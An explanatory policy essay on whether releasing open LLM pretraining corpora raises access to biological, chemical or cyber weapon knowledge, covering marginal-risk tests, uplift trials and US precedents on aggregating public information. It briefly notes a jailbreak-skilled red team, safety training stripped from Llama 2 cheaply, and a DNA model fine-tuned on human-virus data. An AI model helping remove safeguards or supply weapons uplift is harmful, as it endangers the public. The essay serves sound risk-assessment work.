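# Published pretraining corpora and access to hazardous knowledge

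## Open training corpora and the dispute over what they add to the web

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. This stage is called pretraining, and the text is the pretraining corpus. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) credit pretraining with giving models both the structure of language and broad knowledge about the world. Current corpora run to trillions of tokens, more than any staff could write or read, so developers take most of the text from the web and sort it by machine.

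The leading AI companies now disclose little about their corpora, but a few organisations publish theirs for anyone to download. These include the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle; Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets; and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. *HPLT 3.0* (2025), from a European academic consortium, adds another corpus and names earlier ones from Google and Nvidia. The dispute is over whether publishing these corpora gives anyone new access to hazardous knowledge, meaning information that would materially help someone cause serious harm, chiefly with biological, chemical or cyber weapons.

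### From crawl to corpus

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a small Californian nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008 and gives the archive away for free. Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, put the archive's size at more than 9.5 petabytes. The archive supplied over 80 per cent of the tokens for GPT-3, which OpenAI used to build the first ChatGPT.

Common Crawl's archive covers only part of the web, and its crawl engineer says it is "absolutely not true" that it is a copy of the internet, as people often describe it. Baack explains in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* that the crawler favours domains that many other sites link to, takes only some of the pages on each, and stores little besides HTML. It stops at about three billion pages a month. Facebook and the New York Times are among the sites that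 block it from most or all of their pages. The archive is also hard for a casual reader to use, because it comes as bulk files on Amazon's servers, with each crawl in a separate dataset. Common Crawl publishes it this way partly to stay within the American doctrine of fair use. Apart from spam, the organisation removes almost nothing because of its content. Its director told Baack that one user might need to study a page that another would want removed.

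Nobody trains on such material as it stands. Projects turn it into a curated corpus, one that they make from raw material by extracting, deduplicating, filtering, ranking or labelling documents. The usual steps are these:

1. Text extraction: software strips away the web code and keeps the readable text.
2. Language selection: a classifier guesses the language of each document, and the project keeps the languages it wants.
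3. Deduplication: software finds exact and near copies of a document and keeps one.
4. Quality filtering: simple rules and trained classifiers throw out spam, gibberish and text that scores badly against some chosen example of good writing.
5. Mixing: the project combines the surviving web text with other sources, such as academic papers, computer code and encyclopedias, in proportions that it has tested.

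*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), Ai2's report on its latest family of models, describes how Ai2 cut 252.6 billion documents from 104 web crawls to 9.7 billion, about one in 26. Ai2 then sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality. Web pages make up about three quarters of the text used to train the models.

A developer can publish a model without publishing the corpus it was trained on. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers set by training) and run the model. Ettinger and colleagues reserve the term "fully open" for releases that also include the data, the code and the intermediate versions of the model. For Olmo 3, Ai2 published both its pretraining mix of roughly six trillion tokens and the pool of nine trillion from which it drew the mix. Ai2's research agent DR Tulu came with weights, training data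 and code, but it does not qualify under the strict definition in *Project Greenhouse* (2026), because its makers started from an open-weight model whose own pretraining data is not fully available. Still, fully open releases are no longer rare. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on a model trained with AMD's chips, cites nine earlier reports on such releases.

### The already-public argument

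Every web page in a curated corpus was open to the crawler when it was collected, and generally to anyone with a browser. The raw archive and much of the code for processing it are free, so a person with enough money and patience could rebuild these corpora without asking their publishers. Most of the processing removes text. Someone with a particular question already has better tools, since a search engine ranks live pages in a fraction of a second and an AI assistant answers in a paragraph, while several billion documents in bulk files are awkward to consult.

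Defenders of release can also argue that withholding a corpus would not remove any pages from the web. It would not hold back the biggest developers either, since Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI run their own crawlers. It would hurt academics and small laboratories, including those that study how to make models safer. Common Crawl's director argued from principle, telling Baack that a machine should have the right to read any page a human may read. "Ripping pages out of the internet" is, on this view, the wrong way to change what a model does, and controls should apply at the point of use instead.

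### The aggregation argument

The same director explained why Common Crawl is useful even though its pages are already public. A crawler is hard to start and run, the director said, and a researcher who needs a billion pages before beginning a study faces a great deal of work, which the archive saves. Hugging Face likewise describes the purpose of its FineWeb corpora as "lowering the barriers to entry" for anyone who wants to pretrain a strong model. If republishing public text added nothing, these organisations would have wasted years of effort.

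On this view, a collection reduces the time, money and skill needed to find, recognise and gather the relevant documents. In beekeeping, to take a harmless example, web search works well for someone who wants to know how to stop a colony from swarming. It works poorly for someone who wants every document on the subject, because search engines show the top results for a query and never a complete list. An out-of-print manual, a county leaflet and a thread on a Slovenian forum each have to be found separately. Once they are together, a reader can see where two authors contradict each other, or fill in a step that one of them left out. This is aggregation, which makes documents more useful together than they were when scattered. If that scattering is part of what keeps a dangerous subject safe, a curated corpus weakens the protection even though no page in it is new.

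Recent projects have also done much more than copy web text. PDFs make up only about 0.6 per cent of Common Crawl, and corpus builders mostly ignored them until Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) converted them to plain text. The collection holds some 475 million documents, according to *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a model that uses it. Hugging Face's FineTranslations translates web text from other languages into English (InfoQ, 2026). Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), used a small language model to rewrite web documents as step-by-step tutorials, lists of questions and answers, tables and mathematical problems. The resulting dataset, FinePhrase, holds 486 billion tokens.

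It is not clear how much this helps a human reader. Hugging Face wants to lower the cost of training a model, which need not help someone searching for documents. Rewriting by a small model also introduces mistakes. When Niklaus and colleagues examined 1,000 mathematical problems from the model they chose for FinePhrase, only 68 per cent came with complete solutions. Their whole rewriting run took about 14,700 hours of high-end processor time, which comes to under $30,000 at the two dollars an hour that Ai2 assumes for such chips. Either side of the dispute can cite that figure, since a well-funded group could have done the work itself, but publication also gives the result to people who could not.

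Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides compare the release with different things. Writers on AI policy use the term "marginal risk" for the risk a release adds to what people could already do with existing means, which they call the baseline. The argument that the material is already public is strongest when the task is to look up a particular item and the baseline is a search engine or an AI assistant. It is weaker when the task is to list every item of some kind and the baseline is only the raw crawl.

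### Why publishers release, and what they say about misuse

EleutherAI gives the fullest statement of reasons for publishing a training corpus in *The Common Pile v0.1*, its 2025 announcement of eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. (Kandpal and colleagues' paper on the same corpus shares its title.) EleutherAI begins with the scientific case, arguing that research on memorisation, privacy, data filtering and bias is impossible without access to training data. A shared corpus also lets researchers compare two model designs on identical text, and lets outsiders check whether test questions had leaked into the training data.

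Some of the research that uses open corpora, though not all of it, could fairly be called impossible without them. Membership inference is the attempt to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given document was in its training set. Researchers can score such an attempt reliably only if they know the true answer, so *OLMo-Detect* (2026) builds its benchmark on the published data of Ai2's OLMo 2. Heineman (2026), in *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo*, lists similar uses, including tracing a model's behaviour to its pretraining data and studying how models acquire and forget knowledge. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) describes researchers as "left studying a black box" when they lack weights, data and methods.

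EleutherAI's other reason is accountability. Some leading developers warn that their products could generate malware or non-consensual intimate imagery, or that they contain detailed knowledge of weapons of mass destruction. EleutherAI argues that, if so, auditors must be able to confirm that these companies filter such material out of their training sets, and that as of the announcement no company making such claims had disclosed anything about its filtering. The complaint is a good one, but it doesn't require full publication, because an auditor could inspect a corpus under a confidentiality agreement. EleutherAI itself distinguishes release from "mere transparency", though it says it generally prefers release.

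In a footnote, the group also calls the threat of harm from non-consensual intimate imagery "far more substantiated" than the threat from malware generation or information about weapons of mass destruction. It offers no evidence there and says that litigating the matter is out of scope. The comparison is plausible as a remark about documented victims, but it is a weak reason to disregard hazardous knowledge. People worry about weapons mainly because one rare event could do so much harm, and the small number of past cases is little evidence about that risk.

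Ai2 and Hugging Face say less about misuse. In their chapter on pretraining data, Ettinger and colleagues describe filters for spam, adult sites and personal information, but none for hazardous knowledge, and they do not mention that someone might misuse the corpus. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) also block adult sites in *FineWeb2*, a Hugging Face corpus of five billion documents in more than a thousand languages. They list short trial runs, the small share of languages they could test, and benchmarks that fail to measure bias as limitations, but do not mention misuse. The ethics statement for FinePhrase addresses a technical concern, that models may degrade when trained on other models' output, and includes the sentence "We do not filter for or against any specific topics".

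This silence supports neither argument, because a team that had considered the danger and dismissed it could be just as silent as one that had never thought about it. A lack of means to screen documents is a poor explanation, at least at Ai2, which used language models to check the opening of each academic PDF for personal information and removed 4.9 per cent of the collection at that stage.

### Public, findable, usable

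Both arguments tend to conflate three separate questions: whether the text is public, whether anyone can find it, and whether anyone can use it.

Even the term "public" is imprecise. Ai2 filters for personal information because crawlers pick up documents that nobody meant to circulate; Ettinger and colleagues give the example of a bank statement. Text can also stop being public. When Hugging Face tried to download again 303 million PDFs that Common Crawl had truncated, it retrieved 162 million, and it blames dead links for much of the shortfall. Many files that Common Crawl stored whole have presumably disappeared from the live web too, so a corpus built from them would contain text that readers can no longer reach with a browser. Most web text is also under copyright, as Kandpal and colleagues point out, and an open licence on a collection does not cover the documents inside it. The Pile,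 EleutherAI's earlier corpus, has already been the subject of takedown notices.

Finding a document in a collection depends on the tools that come with it. Ai2's 24 topics would put beekeeping in some very broad category. *The FineWeb Concept Atlas* (Monson, 2026) describes much finer labels, with 16,790 concepts applied passage by passage to 14.9 million documents from Hugging Face's collection of educational web pages. Monson offers the labels for training, steering and auditing models, but they would also help someone looking for a subject. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) is about full-text search over training data.

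Using a document is harder than finding it. Someone with every book on beekeeping still needs hives and the experience to tell a healthy colony from a sick one, and a weapon likewise takes far more than reading. So even if a corpus makes documents easier to find, that does not yet show that it makes anyone more dangerous. Nor can we conclude that anyone could have found the documents before just because they were public.

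Text that a novice can't understand can still be used to train a model, though, and the model may then explain it to the novice. Training on a whole corpus is expensive. Ettinger and colleagues put the computing cost of their 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model at about $2.75 million. Once someone has found a few thousand suitable documents, adding them to the training of an existing open-weight model costs a small fraction of that.

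## The marginal-risk test for model weights, applied to datasets

The argument about corpora follows the pattern of an older one about model weights. Some researchers had shown that an open-weight model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and others answered that the same information was on the internet. Both statements were true. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that people could reach opposite conclusions from such facts unless they said what they were comparing the models with. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as the ones behind chatbots.)

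Their remedy was to judge an open model by its marginal risk. They set out six steps, based on threat modelling, the method computer-security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how:

1. Threat identification: name the misuse, the people who might attempt it and the resources they have.
2. Existing risk: establish how serious the problem already is without open models.
3. Existing defences: describe what already prevents or limits the harm, whether technical (spam filters, say) or legal.
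4. Evidence of marginal risk: show what open models add, given the answers to steps 2 and 3.
5. Ease of defence: judge how far new or adapted defences could deal with the addition.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions: state what the conclusion depends on, including any guesses about future models.

When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete study may still be right, but can't establish an increase in risk by itself. In their own trial runs, they judged the marginal risk as of early 2024 to be low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers and defenders had long had tools for that job. They judged it considerable for faked sexual images of real people, because open image models had made it much easier for non-experts to target a particular person and the defences were poor. The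 25 authors include staff of EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Meta, all of which publish models or data, but the finding on faked images shows that the test doesn't excuse every release.

According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations still do not systematically compare open models with existing tools.

### How the US government used the idea

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, took up the idea in a July 2024 report on open-weight models that the White House had ordered. In the *Background* chapter, NTIA (2024) counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions. The risk must be greater with open weights than with closed ones, it must be greater than the risk from other technology, such as internet search engines, and it must come from future releases, beyond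 the models that anyone can already download.

NTIA then applied the test to weapons in its *Public Safety* chapter. It found that no model of the time, open or closed, helped with weapons-related tasks more than open sources on the internet did. It was less sure about future models, "especially those trained on confidential, proprietary, or heavily curated datasets" relevant to weapons. FineWeb and Ai2's pool cover the whole range of the web, so they are not datasets of that kind, but someone could try to extract such a dataset from them.

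NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised against restricting open weights for the time being. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and keep the ability to act. It also acknowledged that, under this test, the evidence needed to justify a restriction might appear only after a model is released and nobody can take it back.

### What changes when the release is text

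Kapoor and colleagues define openness by weights alone. Their paper treats training data largely as a benefit, for some of the same scientific reasons EleutherAI gives. But a published corpus shares two of the properties that worry people about open weights. Nobody can recall it once others have copied it, and the publisher can't see what people do with their copies.

In other respects, releasing text is less worrying than releasing model weights. A model replies in plain language, adapts its explanation to the person asking and can point out mistakes, whereas a corpus leaves all of that to the reader. Training a capable model on a whole corpus is also expensive, as the cost of training Olmo 3 showed.

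States don't need a published corpus because they can run their own crawlers, and a novice with a laptop can do little with several billion documents in bulk files. The people who could gain most from misusing a corpus are those who can program and have some money and a harmful purpose, but lack the means to build such a collection themselves. Nobody knows how many of them there are. A threat assessment that covers only "terrorists" in general, without considering this group, has not really completed the first step of the marginal-risk test.

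The record of past attacks provides some evidence about existing risk. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a RAND study, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) counted 36 attacks with biological weapons among 209,706 terrorist attacks over fifty years. The median death toll was zero. This record doesn't show how bad a rare success would be, but it does suggest that something besides a shortage of public text has limited such attacks, whether a lack of skill or of any wish to try.

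Some existing defences limit access to hazardous information, while others make it harder to use. Search companies and AI providers can log queries, refuse some of them and drop pages from their results, and website owners can take pages down. A person searching a downloaded corpus avoids all of these measures. Laws against weapons, controls on materials and the difficulty of laboratory work remain in place whatever the person has read. Kapoor and colleagues suggest in a footnote that access to information may not be a major barrier to biological attacks, and that stronger interventions might be possible at later stages. NTIA makes the same point about weapons generally. If they are right, a corpus weakens only the less important defences.

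### Lookup, enumeration and training material

The fourth step, evidence of marginal risk, has no single answer for a corpus because people can use one in at least three ways, each with different existing alternatives. They can look up an answer, try to find all or most documents on a subject (enumeration), or feed the text to a model. They can feed it to a model through training or through retrieval, in which software picks out relevant passages for the model to answer from.

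| Use | Harmless example | Baseline | What a curated corpus could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | How to stop a colony of bees from swarming | Search engines and AI assistants | Little, apart from pages that have left the live web and privacy from the search company |
| Enumeration | Every document on beekeeping | Search engines, bibliographies, review articles and AI research tools; for a skilled user, the raw crawl | Less time and money per document, and fewer documents missed |
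| Training or retrieval | A model that knows beekeeping, or can consult a library on it | Existing open-weight models, other corpora and whatever text the user could gather alone | Clean text that the model has not already learned from |

Web search already does lookup well, so a corpus could add much only to the other two uses. Suppose that a crawl holds 2,000 documents on beekeeping, and that a patient searcher would find 400 of them in a month, while good topic labels would turn up 1,600 in an afternoon. All of the documents are public either way, but the labeled corpus quadruples the number found and saves a month. If the fifty best manuals were among the first 400, though, the searcher already had nearly everything worth reading. For well-studied subjects, a review article may have identified the best sources years ago. Enumeration should help most where no such guide exists and the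 useful details are in obscure places.

The marginal risk of training on a published corpus depends first on what information the available models already contain. Developers trained many of them on Common Crawl, so a corpus drawn from the same archive may add little. It could add more to a model whose developer had kept a subject out of its training data, as the Deep Ignorance project did with biology. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gave NTIA the example of Evo, a model of DNA sequences. Less than a month after Evo's release, someone had fine-tuned it (trained it further) on data from a class of viruses that infect humans. The Center concluded that a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous capability "is far from final" once the weights are public.

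In a case like Evo's, the risks of the dataset and the model depend on each other. An assessment of the dataset made before a suitable model exists may find almost no risk, and so may an assessment of the model without the dataset. Both can be correct when they are made and still miss the risk of the combination. Combining the two is not always expensive. NTIA cites researchers who removed the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200, although teaching a model a new subject is a different and probably larger job.

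New defences are in one way simpler for data than for model weights, because a publisher can be surer of having deleted a document from a file than anyone can be of having removed a fact from a trained model. But deletion affects only later copies, and anyone who kept the earlier version can compare the two and see what the publisher took out. Screening a dataset before release is therefore much more useful than cleaning it up afterwards.

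The last step would require an assessment of a corpus to state its assumptions about the user's skill, the cost of searching billions of documents, and the models the user can combine with the text. All three change quickly.

### Trials with a search engine as the control

The best evidence on baselines comes from uplift trials. Researchers give one group of people an AI model, leave a control group with the ordinary internet, and measure the uplift, which is how much better the first group does.

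The early trials used models that are now several generations old. Mouton and colleagues asked twelve teams of three researchers to plan an imaginary biological attack over seven weeks. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Experts scored the plans for viability on a nine-point scale. The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with models averaged 3.30, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough to carry out. One team member said that instead of using the model, they could "go into a paper and get 90 percent of what [we] need".

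An additional team, recruited for its skill at getting round models' safeguards, scored highest of all at 5.24, but that skill turned out to be irrelevant. Mouton and colleagues attributed the team's good marks for biology to careful reading of the academic literature, which they thought might be the more worrying resource. This is weaker support for the aggregation argument than it seems, because the team's plan did not go through the formal scoring discussion, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A deduction of that size would have cost the team first place.

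OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4, without web browsing. Accuracy was higher with GPT-4 by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant, and the model saved no time. OpenAI also found from participants' search histories that detailed papers, even on dangerous subjects, were easier to find than it had expected. This gives some support to the already-public argument, at least for looking up information.

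Three more studies appeared in 2026. The closest to real laboratory work is from Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants attempted five tasks that represented skills used in work with viruses. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed.

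Only 4 of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), against 5 of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The success rate for growing cells in culture was higher with a model (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), but the difference just missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 monitored steps, a larger proportion of people with models than without reached the step. In a post hoc analysis of all the tasks pooled, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

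The trial had less statistical power than its size suggests. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group to finish. Because so few did, they calculated that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The main result therefore rules out a very large effect, but the trial could have missed a moderate one.

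Results were different for work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose a little more than threefold. On three of the four problem sets with scores from experts working without AI, the novices with models beat the experts.

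Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights ran the third study, on attack planning. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited 527 non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks. Some used a language model, while the control group had a conventional search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. The researchers counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both in plans that people wrote from scratch with the model and in plans that they revised with it.

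Only the radiological plans met that standard, and Amazon says it added safeguards before wider release and found in a retest that the model no longer crossed the thresholds. Graders rated some of the model's instruction as expert-level in all four fields, from 19 per cent of cases in biology to 69 per cent in chemistry, yet people with a search engine did about as well in three of them. Finding alarming documents in a corpus is likewise not enough to show that the corpus creates a new danger.

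### What the trials imply about access to text

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests, based on the trials as a whole, that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. The results are consistent with this, but the studies differ in so many ways that it is hard to attribute the contrast to any one cause. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, are more pessimistic and argue that models can already guide motivated users. The trials don't refute this argument, because an average over paid novices is weak evidence about what one determined person could do, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

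The control group's failure rate may be the most relevant figure for corpora. Its 76 members could search the public web for eight weeks, and 71 did not complete the core tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone do a delicate task may teach more than reading about it. If hands-on skill is the obstacle, better access to text should make little difference.

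Text could matter more in planning and analysis. For one set of problems, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper, and the advantage of having a model disappeared. The control group scored 0.582 and the group with models 0.534, which is statistically about the same. Zhang and colleagues think that supplying the paper turned a literature search into a reading exercise. If so, much of the models' contribution elsewhere may have been finding the right text, and a well-organised collection might provide some of the same help.

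One result is limited support for that conclusion. The researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for those problems, the models did not receive the paper, and no group attempted the problems without the paper. Another of their findings points the other way, because it concerns error correction, which a corpus does not do. Across the whole study, models raised the rate at which major errors were corrected in participants' answers by an estimated 37 percentage points, and Zhang and colleagues think this may explain the gains better than information gathering does.

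These trials varied the assistant while all participants could reach roughly the same public text, so they don't measure what a corpus adds. A trial that did would hold the assistant fixed and vary the text or its organisation. No published trial appears to have compared people who have a curated corpus with people who have a search engine.

Such a trial could use a harmless subject. *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (2026) offers a workable pattern. In that experiment, AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves) worked with a 709-page wiki. The researchers kept the text of the pages identical, byte for byte, and changed only the index, the summaries and the search tool across 960 runs in random order. A similar trial on beekeeping could give one group web search, another the raw crawl, and a third a cleaned and labelled corpus, then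 count how many relevant documents each group found per hour and per dollar. Experienced beekeepers could then judge whether the extra documents contained anything worth knowing. The trial would not show how far the result carried over to weapons, but it would replace much of the guesswork about how much time and money searching takes.

### When the baseline moves

Even a good comparison can mislead if its baseline keeps changing. Each published release becomes part of the baseline for the next one, and as the amount of dangerous material already available grows, any new release appears to add less.

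*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that comparing each new model only with existing ones is a slippery slope that could let the total risk grow exponentially. It objects most to using this method for open weights, which nobody can withdraw. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a similar "boiling frog" worry, that risk could rise across the whole field without anyone noticing. It adds that developers don't agree on a baseline. Some compare a model with human performance, others with an earlier state of the world, their own last model or a competitor's.

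*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of the company's best closed model in tests of practical biological knowledge before its release in August 2025. Open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about the same, so the new model added little by comparison. But the best models in the test were also within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so being no worse than other models was by then little reassurance.

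Corpus releases could also pass the test one by one and still add up to a large increase in access. Suppose a publisher will release anything that reduces the effort of finding documents by no more than a fifth, compared with the best corpus already available. Cleaning, deduplication, PDF conversion, topic labels and a search index each pass in turn. If each reduces the effort by a fifth, the five releases together reduce it by about two thirds, since 0.8⁵ is about 0.33.

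AI agents complicate the comparison further. An agent that searches the web for hours can do a fair amount of enumeration, which until recently was the corpus's main advantage. That raises the baseline and makes the corpus matter less. But an agent that can write and run code can also sift bulk files for someone who could never have done so alone, so the novice ruled out in the first step has to be considered again. A RAND report on AI and biological software similarly warns that agents may let people with little expertise use tools that once required specialists.

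Hong and colleagues blocked the AI summaries that search engines now show, and Zhang and colleagues had their control group turn them off. This was reasonable because both teams wanted to isolate the effect of the models. But few people still use the internet without these summaries, so anyone who takes the trials' "internet only" results as the baseline for a corpus will overstate what the corpus adds to lookup.

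Defenders of the marginal test have a reasonable reply to the charge of drift. The test assesses only whether withholding a particular release would prevent harm, and that depends on everything already available, including older corpora that can't be recalled. The test's users also did not present it as permission to publish. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework can't settle a release decision because it doesn't weigh the benefits against the risk, and NTIA says the existence of other unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute one more.

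The reply is correct, but it doesn't account for accumulated risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points to a comparison with European transport, where regulators require a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. That rule can hold total risk steady in transport because a new train usually replaces an old one. A new corpus is added to the existing ones, so total risk can grow even if each corpus meets the rule.

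Publishers could compare a corpus with today's alternatives and with a fixed baseline, such as web search and the raw crawl as they stood in a stated year. The first comparison would show whether withholding this release could still do any good, and the second would show the cumulative change across the series of releases. Publishers would also need to repeat these comparisons. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that models need repeated evaluation because a comparison at release can't settle what harm follows later, and it proposes set triggers for a new evaluation. For a corpus, the obvious triggers are a new search index, a new set of labels or an agent that can use the files, since any of these can make unchanged text easier to find.

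## Earlier US decisions on gathering public information in one place

Long before anyone published a training corpus, American courts and agencies argued about whether making public material easier to find changes anything. Three of their decisions, on criminal records, accident scenarios for chemical plants, and federal maps, are relevant to corpora.

### Criminal records and practical obscurity

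The FBI compiles criminal histories, known as rap sheets, from reports that local, state and federal agencies send it. By 1989 it had rap sheets on more than 24 million people. A rap sheet lists arrests, charges, convictions and prison terms, most of which also appear in public court records.

A CBS News correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked the FBI for its records on four members of the Medico family, whose company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. They made the request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which requires federal agencies to release records on request unless an exemption applies. According to the Reporters Committee, they sued in 1979 and the case took ten years to reach the Supreme Court. By then three of the Medicos had died and the FBI had released their records. The remaining dispute concerned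 only those entries about Charles Medico that were already matters of public record.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989) that the FBI could withhold rap sheets, its compilations of individuals' criminal records. The Freedom of Information Act exempts law-enforcement records if their release could reasonably be expected to cause an unwarranted invasion of privacy. An appeals court had held that a person has little privacy left in facts on the public record. The Supreme Court disagreed and adopted the government's term "practical obscurity" for the protection people get when records about them are open but so scattered that hardly anyone will find them all. It saw "a vast difference" between searching courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country and reading a computerised summary in one place. It wrote that a compilation's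 power to affect privacy "outstrips the combined power of the bits of information contained within".

Nobody had measured how long the search would take. The Court inferred that compiling made a difference because the government had spent money on preparing and indexing the files, and the journalists would not have needed FOIA if the summaries had been freely available. The aggregation argument about corpora relies on the same inference from the compilers' efforts. This inference is a good reason to think that compiling saves effort, but it doesn't show how much. The Court had firmer evidence of what lawmakers thought. Forty-seven states restricted access to criminal-history summaries even though the individual events were public, and Congress had opened the FBI's files only to particular users, such as banks and the nuclear industry.

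The Supreme Court weighed the privacy interest against the purpose of FOIA, which is to let citizens see what their government is doing. Medico's record would have revealed almost nothing about the congressman or the Pentagon. Because privacy would also outweigh disclosure for any other private citizen, the Court set a general rule instead of leaving judges to decide each case. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Brennan, accepted the result but not the rule. He wrote that if a rap sheet showed that a candidate for Congress had been convicted of tax fraud five years earlier, releasing that information could hardly count as an invasion of privacy.

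The decision concerns only what a federal agency must release under one statute. A footnote separates that question from whether a person could sue for invasion of privacy or claim a constitutional right. The decision does not forbid a private company from sending clerks to courthouses to compile the same record.

### Chemical-plant accident scenarios

The Clean Air Act requires plants that handle dangerous substances to file risk management plans with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). One part of each plan, the off-site consequence analysis, describes what an accidental release could do to the surrounding community, in the worst case and in other scenarios. The EPA proposed to distribute the plans over the internet and on CD-ROM. The FBI learned of the proposal in December 1997, and the argument over whether it would help terrorists eventually went to Congress.

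Congress responded with the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999), which suspended most public access to the scenarios for up to a year. During that time, the President had to assess how much posting the scenarios online would increase the risk of terrorism and other crime, and how far public disclosure gave companies an incentive to prevent accidents. The President then had to issue a rule, based on the assessment, that minimised the risk of both crime and accidents.

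The Department of Justice (2000) published its assessment of the criminal risk that April. It discussed how vulnerable the United States was to terrorist attack, particularly with chemical weapons. In the terms that researchers later applied to AI models, this was evidence about the threat and the existing risk. Evidence about how much posting the information would add to that risk was much harder to find. Officials had not put the national collection online, and since August 1999 Congress had forbidden them to, so there was no record of misuse to examine and the department had to forecast the effect. Anyone who assesses a collection before its release has to do the same, which is a reason to state the assumptions behind the forecast and to check it later. Congress provided for some checking by ordering a report on plant security within three years and a review of the rule within six.

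Under the rule, anyone could read the scenarios in government reading rooms, but they were not posted online, which would have allowed what RAND later called "easy and anonymous access". Congress had already decided much of this design. It guaranteed everyone paper copies for a limited number of plants anywhere in the country, and ordered a central database that people could read but not copy. Qualified researchers could get the data with the plants' names included if they did not share it. Most plants had to hold a public meeting within six months to explain what their plans meant for the neighbourhood, though small businesses could post a summary instead.

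Under this arrangement, a resident could fairly easily look up a nearby plant, but anyone who wanted the scenarios for every plant in the country would have to collect them a few at a time. Congress also barred officials from publishing any statewide or national ranking of named plants derived from the scenarios, evidently because lawmakers thought a ranking could be dangerous in itself.

The restrictions had large gaps. They applied only to "covered persons", mainly officials, contractors and the approved researchers. States could still release data they had collected under their own laws, and officials could release a plant's scenario once its owner had published it without restriction. In a newspaper opinion piece, *Internet, EPA and Terrorism?*, Logomasini complained that Congress should have stopped anyone from putting the information online and that the final rule "may well ensure Internet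 posting".

This case is a less direct precedent for corpora than the rap sheets. Companies wrote the scenarios because the law required them to, so the rule partly withheld new information as well as limiting the collection of existing information. Only the ban on rankings deals purely with what people can learn from how information is arranged, since it would have applied even to a list of plants whose individual scenarios people could read on paper.

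### RAND's screening of federal maps

After the attacks of September 2001, federal agencies began taking maps and site data off the web, under time pressure and with little guidance from above. In *Mapping the Risks* (2004), Baker, Lachman and colleagues at RAND tried to give them a consistent method. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which makes maps for the American military and intelligence services, commissioned the study. It covered geospatial information ranging from satellite images and nautical charts to written descriptions of locations.

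One group of analysts worked out what different attackers would need to know, while another searched more than 5,000 federal websites to see what the government was publishing. The second group found 465 programmes, offices and initiatives that released geospatial information, and from these it chose the 629 datasets that looked most likely to contain sensitive information. Because of this selection, the results probably overstate the share of sensitive material in federal data as a whole.

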